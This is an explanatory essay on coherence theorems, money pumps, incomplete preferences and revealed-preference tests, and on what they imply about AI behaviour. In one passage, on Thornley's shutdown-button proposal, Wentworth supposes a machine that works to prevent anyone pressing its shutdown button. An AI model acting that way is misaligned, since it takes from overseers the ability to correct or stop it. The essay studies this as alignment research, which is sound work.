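As part of the black-box view, Steiner objected to Thornley that a chooser that remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them will come to look as if it had complete preferences. A later commenter asked whether such a chooser would satisfy completeness whenever it faced a decision for the second time.

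Thornley said it would not. Suppose the collector once chose the egg over the album. Because she turned down the album, the rule now stops her from taking the album with a dollar removed. But she may still choose either way between the egg and the album, between the album and the egg with a dollar removed, or between the egg and the album with a dollar added. He granted that after a wide enough variety of choices she would have to act as if her preferences were complete. But depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen.

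Suppose she later takes the album over the egg. She has now turned down both, so the rule stops her from choosing a poorer version of either. She will take the egg over the poorer album and the album over the poorer egg, as an indifferent person would, so we can no longer detect the gap in her preferences by making one option worse. But if we add a dollar to the egg, she may still choose the album, because neither option is worse than anything she has turned down. An indifferent person would take the egg and the dollar. So Steiner is right about a chooser who keeps meeting the same options, but one who keeps meeting better options can still reveal gaps.

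Another commenter asked Thornley to consider the resources that the memory uses. A chooser that has to store everything it ever refused might get better results by using those resources for something else. So a designer or a selection process might not produce choosers that follow the rule, even if the rule works.

### Petersen's theorems

A chooser can also lose out by being too cautious. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell recall an agent that Wentworth had described four years earlier, which never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth had thought that the agent wasn't necessarily defeating itself, but by 2023 he believed that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

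Thornley gives an example of how this can happen. If the collector makes only trades that she strictly prefers, she is safe from the pump that costs her a dollar. But if she is offered a swap of the egg for the album, and then of the album for the egg plus a dollar, she won't make the first trade, so she keeps the plain egg and misses a free dollar. Thornley's own rule doesn't clearly solve this problem, because it mentions only options she has already turned down, and at node 1 she hasn't turned anything down.

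Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a different rule avoids both kinds of loss. The chooser eliminates every available plan that leads to something worse than another plan does, and follows any plan that remains. Later, it also avoids any plan that leads to something worse than a plan available earlier would have. In the case of the free dollar, the collector's plans lead to the egg, the album, or the egg and a dollar. She eliminates the plan that leads to the egg alone and may follow either of the others. In the original pump, she eliminates the plan that leads to the poorer egg.

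Petersen calls a chooser invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The theorems require only that no cycle of "at least as preferred" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Under this condition, a chooser that follows the rule is invulnerable when there is no uncertainty, whether it makes a fresh plan at each node or uses backward induction.

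With uncertainty, the result for fresh planning requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the chooser plans to do afterwards, but the result for backward induction doesn't need that restriction. These results answer a commenter's objection that the rule might be irrational with lotteries, at least within Petersen's model of finite decision trees.

Petersen also addresses Steiner's worry, under the name "trammelling", which means that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the chooser is free to pick. Petersen argues that no trammelling happens if the chooser knows the structure of the decision tree, because the chooser selected a whole plan at the start and is only carrying it out. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that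 doesn't mean it preferred the hay to the water.

If the tree turns out to have branches that the chooser had never considered, some trammelling can occur, but only if those branches add new options. Even then, if the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it, the chooser can always pick the best option in any group. With a range of eggs and a range of albums, for example, the collector can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

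Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. As he understood the rule, the chooser picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. His concern came from Thornley's proposal to give AI systems gaps in their preferences between outcomes where someone presses their shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does, so that they have no reason to interfere with the button. A machine that arbitrarily settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button might then work to prevent anyone from pressing it. Wentworth said that the machine's behavior is what matters for this purpose, not which plans were permissible before it started.

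Petersen agreed that the rule isn't enough to make a machine safe to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to do that. But Petersen denied that a chooser's picks show complete preferences. Someone who chooses from A, an improved A and B might take B today and the improved A tomorrow, so we can't infer from today's choice that they strictly prefer B.

The two of them nearly agreed that the question was whether a capable system's *revealed* preferences, the ones we can infer from its behaviour, can stay incomplete. Petersen's theorems settle whether incomplete preferences force a chooser into a sure loss. They don't fully settle Wentworth's question, because someone indifferent between the best egg and the best album would also choose freely between them.

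### Exploitation and prediction

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the wider argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). Riley Harris, summarising the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three claims that would together let us predict how AI systems will behave: that they will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false.

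If the collector follows Petersen's rule, nobody can exploit her, yet no utility function represents her preferences. She is therefore a counterexample to the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. Defenders of the claim can reply that choosers like her are rare or that her rule has drawbacks, but they would then be relying on evidence about which systems people build rather than on the money pump argument.

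On whether AI systems will avoid exploitation at all, a commenter on Thornley's essay observed that changing one's preferences to fit the axioms can mean giving up something one cares about, which may be worse than an occasional loss to a money pump. A system that is good at forecasting might also avoid most money pumps and lose little in the rest.

The claim about prediction would remain doubtful even if every system had complete preferences, because we would still need to know what those preferences were about, as we do with Thornley's ice-cream trader.

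## How the description of the options decides what a theorem says

The theorems so far have taken the list of options as given. Soup counts as the same option whether it is chosen on Monday or Tuesday, from a short menu or a long one. If we drop that convention and let an option's description include everything that happens, any behaviour maximises some utility function. We would then learn nothing about a system from a theorem that concludes only that it maximises a utility function.

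### One history worth 1 and the rest worth 0

When the lunch-chooser takes soup on Monday and fish on Tuesday from the same menu, a utility function over dishes fits these picks only if it gives both dishes the same utility. But we can instead define utility over the four possible two-day histories, giving 1 to "soup, then fish" and 0 to the other three. The lunch-chooser's picks then maximize utility.

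In a world without chance, the general proof is just as short. Let h₀ be the whole history that a system produces, and set

u(h₀) = 1, and u(h) = 0 for every other history h.

No other behaviour available to the system would have produced a history with a utility above 1, so its behaviour maximises u. AI Impacts cites Rohin Shah's discussion of this point and concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

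If the world involves chance, the same policy can lead to many histories. We then give a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is one that the policy might take at that point, and 0 to the rest. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, and no other policy can have a higher expected utility.

Shah's own version gives a utility of 1 at each step where the system does what its policy would do, and adds up the steps. This can make deviating from the policy better than following it if the world may end early. Suppose that following the policy ends the world after one step, for a total of 1, while a single deviation allows ten more steps that all follow the policy, for a total of 10. A commenter fixed this by giving 0 at every step after the first deviation. Shah said he had been assuming a world that never ends.

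We can write down a function like this only if we already know what the system does, so the one for the lunch-chooser's two days doesn't help us predict Wednesday's lunch.

In a 2018 essay, Shah used the construction to argue against the idea that we can infer dangerous goals from intelligence alone. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action labelled "A". Both maximise some utility function, but it's hard to see either as having a goal, or to say what exploiting it would mean. He agreed that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorems.

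### States and histories

In 2019, Richard Ngo examined Shah's objection and compared two ways of describing what a system's preferences are about. They can be about states, which are snapshots of the world at a moment, or about trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions.

He imagines a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. Like Thornley's ice-cream trader, she has wasted her money if she cares only about where she ends up, but perhaps not if she cares about the whole trip.

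Ngo thinks describing options as states leaves out too many ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, since the records could be missing or false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

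Trajectories can represent these goals, but they can also represent any others. Using states instead doesn't fully solve the problem. A traveller who is indifferent between all states can take any route without being incoherent. She also never returns to the same state, because she is older and remembers the journey. If those differences can matter to her, she never chooses between the same two states twice. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and preferred to talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective.

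John Wentworth thought it was misleading to conclude from this that "all behavior can be rationalized" as maximising expected utility. He replied that the theorems fit every system only if we choose an uninteresting notion of outcomes. With a more useful notion, they can turn out to be wrong about a bacterium looking for food, which would teach us something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it.

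Shah agreed that the right assumptions are often obvious for a particular system. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that a machine is intelligent. By the end the two largely agreed, though Wentworth thought many readers of Shah's essay had come away believing that the theorems have fewer useful applications than they do.

They also agreed that the construction loses force if we know how a system would behave in situations that never arise, but this depends on the situations. Shah's step-by-step version fits any complete policy, including what it would do after histories that never happen. Choices between whole histories might not fit. Suppose the lunch-chooser could order two days of lunches in advance, and preferred "soup, then fish" to "fish, then soup", "fish, then soup" to "soup twice", and "soup twice" to "soup, then fish". Its preferences would run in a circle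 even though the options are histories.

### The last apple

The description of the options matters for single choices too. Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the basket holds only one, he politely takes nothing, but if it holds two, he takes one. Like the diner with the frogs' legs, he violates Sen's condition α, because removing an apple he didn't take changes his choice.

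His manners are consistent, though. He would most like to take an apple and leave one for somebody else, then to take nothing, and least of all to take the last apple. This ranking explains both picks if we count "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as separate options.

Sen concluded that we can't tell from choices alone whether they are consistent. We also need to know something about what the chooser is trying to do, or which rules he follows.

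Under the new description, the guest never faces some of the menus that the theorem assumes, because "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" can't both be on offer at once. And if we may add whatever details we like, we can make any record consistent. Suppose we write the whole menu into each option, as in "soup from a menu of soup and fish". The lunch-chooser's four menus then contain nine different options, and no option appears on two menus. All 24 possible tables of its choices therefore fit a ranking, including the circular ones.

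In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives someone else of it, which is a good reason to prefer leaving it. The fact that an apple came from a menu with three entries is not, by itself, a reason to want it more or less.

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular. We can break the circle by treating "staying at home instead of going to Rome" and "staying at home instead of going mountaineering" as different options,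 but Broome's rule allows this only if avoiding cowardice makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

This gives transitivity some content again, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are rational, as Broome accepts. He argues that if no preference is irrational in itself, any difference between two outcomes could justify treating them as separate, so transitivity wouldn't restrict what people may prefer. The philosopher James Dreier raised a similar worry, that dividing options finely threatens to make the axioms trivial, and suggested asking people whether they were drawing the distinction. This requires a subject who can answer, so it would work with Maurice but not with a pigeon.

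A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. This test doesn't depend on what is rational. If a robot twitches in a random sequence, nobody is likely to care which sequence it is, so any outcome that includes this sequence also includes others, and no utility function can favour this one alone. Ngo answered that the test relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments don't add much once we have those facts.

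### What the chooser knows

An option's description can also include facts that the chooser doesn't know. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a shrub and decides to try a berry. The berry is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry.

Suppose she thinks the berry is 60% likely to be poisonous, and she values a blueberry at 1, poison at −10 and going without at 0. Eating a berry from the shrub has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−10) = −5.6, so she should leave it alone. But if we describe the option as "eating a blueberry", the probability of poison given that option is about zero and its expected utility is about 1, so the same act looks like her best choice.

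A description can also be too vague. "Eating something" doesn't settle whether she eats a berry from the shrub or a cracker from her bag. Schwarz argues that we want options to leave out anything the chooser is unsure of and still distinguish every act available to her, but that no ordinary description always does both.

This makes it harder to judge a record of choices from the outside. If the dinner guest takes an apple from a basket that holds only one, he may be breaking his own rule, or he may not have noticed that it was the last. Even if we know what he picked and what was in the basket, we can't tell which.

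### Values that attach only to the end

We can limit the part of the world that the utility function covers instead of deciding separately which details matter. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) defines utility only over the final state.

In this setting, the chooser sees the current state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. The chooser's policy may depend on the state and the time. Each final state has a value, and nothing earlier has value of its own. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, as with the rock modeled as valuing everything equally. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal *only* in this trivial case, and that these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

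The proof works backwards from the final time. V[S, t] is the best value the chooser can still reach from state S at time t. At the final time, this is the value of S. Before that, it is the highest V among the states that S can lead to in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest V.

1. *An inconsistent pick forces a tie.* Suppose two different states can each lead to X or to Y. From one of them the policy goes to X, so V[X] must be at least V[Y]. From the other it goes to Y, so V[Y] must be at least V[X]. The two are therefore equal.
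2. *The tie carries over to final states.* An optimal policy that reaches X goes on to a final state worth V[X], and likewise for Y. Those two final states must have the same value. If they are the same state, this tells us nothing, because the policy has just taken two routes to one place.
3. *Ties form chains.* If one inconsistency ties P to Q and another ties Q to R, all three have the same value. When chains like this connect every final state, only uniform values fit.
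4. *Otherwise, some other values fit.* We group the final states that must tie, put the groups in an order that agrees with the policy's picks between them, and number them in that order. The numbers are the values.

Step 4 would fail if the picks between groups ran in a circle, so we have to count a circle as an inconsistency too. Suppose the pizza diner starts in one of three rooms, each with a different pair of slices, and picks onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. The diner never makes opposite picks from the same pair, but each slice must be worth at least as much as the one it was picked over, so all three must be worth the same.

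Like Afriat's theorem, this one starts from picks that a constant utility function would fit, and excludes that function before drawing a conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell emphasise that their proof uses no trades, swindlers or money pumps. They also describe an approximate version, in which an inconsistent pick by a nearly optimal policy shows that two values are close rather than exactly equal.

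### Three states and 27 policies

A small case shows how much the theorem rules out. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and one step. From any state, the chooser can move to either of the others or stay. A policy specifies one destination for each starting state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Wentworth and Lorell don't work through this case, and the counts below are this report's own.

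Every starting state offers the same three destinations, so each destination a policy picks must have the highest value. Three policies each use only one destination, and each fits a strict ranking with that destination at the top. Another 18 use exactly two destinations, which must tie for the highest value, though the third can be worth less. The last six use all three, so all three must have equal value. One of these six is the policy of always staying put, which is the example in the original proof.

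| What the values may attach to | Policies that fit |
|---|---|
| Single steps, such as moving from A to B | 27 |
| Final states, if at least two differ in value | 21 |
| Final states, if no two have the same value | 3 |

Allowing rewards for single steps leaves a theorem with no content, because we can reward whichever step the policy takes. For a policy of staying put, we give 1 for staying and 0 for moving. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their theorem depends on giving earlier steps no reward. They compare it to an electric field. Some arrangement of charges could produce any given field, but a field in empty space has to satisfy strict equations. Likewise, they expect the theorem to be informative only about choices made far from what the chooser values.

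Even with this restriction, the middle row excludes only six policies, and the share it excludes shrinks as the number of states grows. With four states, 24 of the 256 policies fit only uniform values and are excluded. With ten states, the share is less than one in 2,000. Requiring a strict ranking excludes far more policies, but it also excludes anyone who is indifferent between two outcomes.

Extra time before the end doesn't help in this world either. With two steps there are 27 × 27 = 729 policies, of which 567 fit values that aren't all the same. The share is the same as before because the first move doesn't affect where the chooser can end up. An early choice can reveal something about distant goals only if it opens up some endings or closes others off, as buying a one-way ticket does.

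### Paths that never meet

The theorem also requires that different routes lead to the same final state. A commenter in the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gave the example of a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B, each reachable from either door. If only the room matters, a policy of going to room A from the front door and room B from the side door can be the best one only if the rooms are equally valuable. But if the final state includes which door you used, and you get a bonus for going straight ahead, the same policy can be the best one and no longer implies that the rooms are equally valuable.

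We can make the same change to the three-state world. If each final state includes where the chooser started, there are nine final states, each reachable from only one start. Each of the 27 policies then fits a strict ranking that puts its three chosen final states at the top. A final state such as "in B, having come from A" contains the same information as the step from A to B, so including the start in the final state again allows rewards for single steps.

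Steve Byrnes described the general case in the same discussion. If the chooser always starts in the same place and paths branch but never meet again, only one path leads to each ending, so any path is the best way to reach its own ending.

At the level of particles, the present state of the universe determines its past, so in principle a preference never to tell a lie is equivalent to an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. Byrnes considered this mostly an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, many histories lead to the same ending. For example, if you only care what a ledger shows in 2050, you can do as you like until then and alter the ledger. Wentworth agreed, and added that the theorem assumes choosers can observe the whole state of the world, which real ones can't.

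If the chooser is unsure which state it is in, the proof fails because we can no longer work backwards from values attached to states. Covering this case would take a different theorem. Wentworth and Lorell note that such a chooser might use the world to store information for later, such as a shopping list. They would like to derive the chooser's probabilities as well as its values.

Another commenter asked about a chooser that cares about both the final state and the state at one earlier moment. Wentworth answered that the theorem could allow a few rewards before the end, provided they are separated by long stretches without rewards. This would cover someone who wants to pass an exam in June and find a job by December, but not someone who cares how she behaves every minute.

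### Money as a measuring stick

Before he worked on the toy theorem, Wentworth defended a different restriction, which uses a resource to measure preferences. Suppose a diner pays $1 to swap anchovy pizza for pepperoni, $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom and $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy. If the diner has a utility function u over toppings and money, and starts with m dollars, then

u(anchovy, m) ≤ u(pepperoni, m − 1) ≤ u(mushroom, m − 2) ≤ u(anchovy, m − 3).

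The diner would have to consider anchovy pizza with $3 less at least as good as anchovy pizza while keeping the $3. If more money is always better when the topping is the same, no utility function of toppings and money can meet this condition. We could still find a utility function that ranks histories of trades instead.

For Wentworth, a resource can work as a measure only if more of it is better, other things being equal, and amounts of it add up, so that three payments of $1 make $3. He expects money and energy to qualify for a wide range of systems, because they are useful for a wide range of goals. A system that wastes them will probably be bad at steering the world toward any particular outcome. He calls this argument intuitive, not mathematical.

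Shah observed that the measure works only if we also assume that the system doesn't care how it uses the resource. That assumption is reasonable for a shop but can be false of people. Someone who enjoys gambling may not mind losing $3 over an evening.

Finding the resource is harder when we don't already know what it is. Wentworth imagined being given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, and asked what program he could run to identify the resources in it. Because he hoped to use the theorems to find agents, he wanted an answer that didn't assume any agents at the start, but he didn't have one.

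### Whether the restriction does the work

The main objection to the toy theorem came from Keith Wynroe, who thought the result was correct but that it reinforced his suspicion that people misuse coherence theorems. In his view, defenders of the argument about AI answer objections like Shah's by restricting the outcomes to ones that people find natural. He thought the maximisers that remain do look dangerous, but that nobody had argued that a superintelligent system would be one of them.

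Wentworth answered that this would be easy to argue for resources, because developers care about resources and can measure how a system uses them, so they will train systems to use them efficiently. By 2024, though, he preferred the argument from distance. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans applies a lot of effort to parts of the world far from itself, and to do that well it must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts.

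Wynroe agreed that a system with long-range plans would be more worrying. But he thought that having long-term plans and preferences about a resource is far from being determined to get as much of it as possible. Many incomplete rankings of states would make a system generally prefer what its developers like without maximising anything. He also thought we can describe almost any system as optimising something far away if we can choose which features of the distant region count.

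The three-state world supports his main objection. The policy of staying put fits a utility function in the first row of the table but no non-trivial one in the second, although the chooser does the same thing in both and only the permitted utility functions have changed. Still, once someone has good grounds for saying that a chooser cares only about final states, the theorem adds to that restriction by showing which policies would be mistakes, and in a larger world that may be far from obvious.

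Favouring simple utility functions instead of imposing a restriction might exclude a random table of picks, but it wouldn't exclude the robot that keeps twitching. Wynroe pointed out elsewhere that if we have to divide outcomes in a complicated way to make behaviour look coherent, the utility function will automatically be complicated too, so we can't infer from that complexity how capable the system is. Another participant in the toy-theorem discussion argued that a strict moral rule, restated as a goal over histories, would take an astronomically long description. That seems wrong, because we can always describe the whole-history function by describing the policy and adding "utility 1 for following it". For example, "utility 1 if the history contains no lies" is hardly longer than "never tell a lie".

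Support for the restriction therefore has to come from facts about the system. A later critic of Shah's essay argued that training provides them, because training that grades later results would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. The reply was that this is a good argument, but it combines the claim that outcomes matter to the system with the claim that a capable system which cares about outcomes will behave in certain ways. The theorems bear only on the second claim. Katja Grace's AI Impacts argument for a general pressure towards coherence is also about how systems change over time.

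The expectations that training can justify depend on what it rewards. If developers scored the canteen's sealed box only on how many diners were satisfied at the end of the month, they would have some reason to expect its choices to fit values assigned to month-end results. If they scored each dish as the box picked it, they would have no such reason, and the relevant count would be the 27 in the first row of the table.

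## How people, animals and language models fare when tested

Once we have decided what counts as an option, we can test whether a chooser meets a theorem's conditions. Researchers have run such tests on shoppers, students, worms and slime moulds, and more recently on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. To interpret the results, we need to know how hard each test is to pass.

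### How to read a pass rate

Suppose we offer 100 people every menu from a set of three dishes, and 80 of them make picks that fit a strict ranking. That pass rate is less impressive than it sounds, because about 25 of the 100 would pass if they all chose at random, since 6 of the 24 possible tables of picks fit a ranking.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often random choices fail it. The three-dish test has a power of 75%. With four dishes, random choices fit a ranking once in 864 attempts on average, so the power is above 99.8%.

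Reinhard Selten's score, from 1991, combines the pass rate with the difficulty of the test:

score = pass rate − share of possible behaviour that would pass.

Our 100 diners score 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. In the experiment with four knitted dresses, about 70% of participants made picks that fit a ranking, but the group scores almost 0.70 because that test is much harder to pass by chance. People who choose at random score about 0 on any test, and everyone scores 0 on a test that nobody can fail, since 1 − 1 = 0.

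Surveys of household spending can come close to being a test that no family could fail. Suppose a family's income rises every year, prices stay the same, and the family spends everything it earns. Each year's purchases then cost more than the previous year's whole budget, so the family could not have bought them earlier. Its choices can only show a preference for later purchases over earlier ones, so the preferences they show can't form a circle, whatever the family buys.

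Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's score to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers to distinguish real successes from passes on tests that almost any behaviour would satisfy. They concluded that accounting for the test's difficulty can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

The score depends on what we count as possible behaviour. With a few menus, we can list every possible combination of choices, but a budget allows infinitely many bundles, so we have to assume how a random shopper would spread purchases across them. Random choice is also only one alternative to maximising a utility function. A shopper who follows a simple habit may pass a test that a random shopper would nearly always fail.

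### How people break the conditions

Sen's condition α requires that removing an option that wasn't chosen does not change the choice. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described a way to make people violate this condition. They asked people to choose between two products, such as cars, restaurants or beers, each better than the other in one respect. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than the other. Few people choose the decoy, but adding it tends to make the product that beats it more popular.

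A ranking can't produce this effect. If everyone satisfies α, anyone who picks one of the original two beers from all three would also pick it from the two, so adding the third can't increase either one's share. If a beer's share is 50% in a group offered two beers and 60% in an otherwise similar group offered three, at least 10% of people must violate α. The true figure could be higher, because some people may switch in the opposite direction.

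We could say that people learn something about the other options from the decoy, as with the frogs' legs, but we would then be describing the options differently.

Transitivity is harder to test because people don't always make the same choice twice. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky used a series of gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some people ignored the small difference in probability and took the larger prize. When choosing between the first and last gambles, they took the better odds because the difference was too large to ignore. Their usual choices therefore formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to do this, so his experiment showed that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

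Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that this kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person may follow different rankings at different times. Suppose a diner wakes up each day with one of these three rankings, each equally likely:

- soup, salad, fish;
- salad, fish, soup;
- fish, soup, salad.

Two of the three rankings put soup above salad, two put salad above fish, and two put fish above soup. Over many lunches, the diner will therefore choose the first dish in each of these pairs two times in three. The diner's most frequent choices form a cycle, even though the diner follows a ranking every day.

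We can still test for this. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three picks in the circle, so for a diner who switches between rankings,

P(soup over salad) + P(salad over fish) + P(fish over soup) ≤ 2.

Every ranking also agrees with at least one of the three, so the sum can't be below 1. The pizza diner, who makes circular picks every time, has a sum of 3 and fails. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the data they examined fit a mixture of rankings. The test is fairly easy to pass with three options, since two-thirds of all possible combinations of the three probabilities pass it, but it gets harder as the number of options grows.

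This defence keeps the diner's preferences transitive at any one moment. But it doesn't give the diner a single utility function, so a theorem about one fixed preference relation still doesn't cover the diner's choices over the month.

People can also have a perfectly good ranking of outcomes and break the conditions on gambles. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices for which many people give answers that don't fit expected utility:

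- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Give nothing a utility of 0. The first pick then requires

u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m), so 0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m).

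The second pick requires the opposite. No utilities fit both picks, because together they violate the independence axiom. Savage admitted that he had made these picks himself when he first saw the problem. He then decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer. That is a natural response if the axioms describe how one ought to choose, but it doesn't help anyone use them to predict what people will do.

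In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, many people's preferences violate P2, one of the axioms of Savage's theorem. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assign probabilities to the colours, the first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds the same amount to both bets. Under P2, changing what happens on yellow shouldn't reverse the ranking of the bets. People with these preferences seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

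In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people choose one bet over another, yet ask a higher price to sell the one they rejected. The chosen bet offers a good chance of a modest prize, and the rejected bet a small chance of a large prize.

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $5. If those prices are accurate, her preferences run in a circle, because she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but the long shot is worth $5 to her and the safer bet only $4. Alternatively, her prices don't measure her preferences, perhaps because thinking about a price draws attention to the size of the prize. In that case, we don't know which of her answers to put into the theorem.

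Different definitions of an agent therefore exclude people for different reasons.

| What the definition requires | Who falls outside it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same pick when unpicked options disappear | People whom a decoy influences | They violate condition α |
| One fixed ranking | People whose ranking changes from day to day | Their usual picks can form a cycle |
| Complete preferences | People with preferential gaps, like the collector with the egg and the album | No ranking with ties fits |
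| Expected utility with known odds | People who choose as in Allais's example | They violate independence |
| Expected utility with the chooser's own probabilities | People who choose as in Ellsberg's example | No probabilities fit their bets |

Not everyone makes these choices, and someone unaffected by decoys may still dislike unknown odds. But a person fails an exact definition of coherence by making a single inconsistent choice, even a minor one, so it's hard to see how anyone could meet it over a long record.

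### How far from consistent

An approximate definition allows some inconsistency, so we need to measure how far a chooser's record is from consistency. For purchases, economists often use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. We multiply each budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a comparison only if the rejected bundle is still affordable on the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

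On each of her two shopping trips, Nora spent $9 when the bundle she bought on the other trip would have cost $6. Her comparisons conflict until we shrink her budgets to $6, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67. Economists would take this to mean that her choices may have wasted about a third of her money.

Afriat also extended his theorem to near misses. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, a record satisfies the relaxed condition at e if and only if a utility function can rationalise it at that level of efficiency. For Nora, this means some utility function ranks each bundle she chose at least as high as anything she could have bought for $6. The result doesn't establish how her bundle compares with the others she could have bought for between $6 and $9.

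The index can also miss a violation altogether. Suppose Nora's second bundle had been 3 soups and 3 fish. It would have cost exactly $9 in the first week, so she could just have afforded it, while her first bundle would still have cost only $6 in the second week. These purchases violate GARP. But if we shrink the first budget by even a cent, she can no longer afford the second bundle and the violation disappears, so her index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* notes that this problem arises only when the two costs being compared are exactly equal.

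Other measures give the same record different scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes two of them. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the observations that are consistent with one another. The original Nora scores 0.5, because we have to discard one of her two trips. Varian's index lets us shrink each budget by a different amount, and the score is the highest average fraction we can keep while making the choices consistent. We need to shrink only one of Nora's budgets, to just under two-thirds of its size, so she scores about 0.83. If we required a score of at least 0.8, she would pass on Varian's index and fail on the other two.

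In a 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues had a large sample of Dutch adults divide a series of budgets between two risky payoffs, and used Afriat's index to measure how consistent their choices were. Many came close to full consistency without reaching it, and those with higher scores tended to be wealthier. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) point out in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* that others have used the index to study patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, and to compare children's consistency with their mathematical ability.

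Many people are covered if we allow some inconsistency, but we have to justify how much. A common cut-off for Afriat's index is 0.95, though that number doesn't follow from the theorem. Lowering the cut-off lets more people pass, but also more random choosers. Suppose that a lower cut-off raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, but raises the share of random choosers who pass from 5% to 50%. Selten's score then falls from 0.55 to 0.40, so by that measure the looser definition describes people less well, even though it covers more of them.

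The right tolerance also depends on what we want to predict. A utility function that is slightly wrong about most purchases may still forecast a shop's weekly sales well. But it would be a poor guide to a single decision with very high stakes, where one departure from it could decide the outcome. Applying an expected-utility theorem to people who almost satisfy its axioms also requires a version of the theorem that allows for small violations, as Afriat supplied for purchases.

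### Worms and slime moulds

Katzen and colleagues tested *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons, by giving it a choice between two kinds of bacteria, one of which supports faster growth.

The researchers held each worm by the middle of its body where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one of the two foods. The worm could move its head between the streams, and electrodes recorded each contraction, or "pump", of its throat. The experiment treated pumps as the money the worm spent on food. Diluting a food raised its price, because the worm then needed more pumps to swallow the same number of bacteria.

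The worms generally preferred the better food, and more strongly if they had been able to sample both beforehand. But when the researchers diluted the better food enough, the worms used most of their pumps on the other one. Across seven combinations of prices and budgets, their average choices never violated GARP.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers estimate that random choices would pass the seven-budget test 87% of the time. The test's power is therefore only 13%, and passing it gives a Selten score of 0.13. The researchers also considered a set of 11 budgets that random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They didn't offer the worms those budgets, but predicted the worms' choices from a curve fitted to the first results, and the predicted choices passed.

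Each worm faced only one of the seven budgets, for 12 minutes, to keep hunger or fullness from affecting the results. Violating GARP takes at least two choices, so no individual worm could have violated it. The choices that satisfied GARP were averages over different worms.

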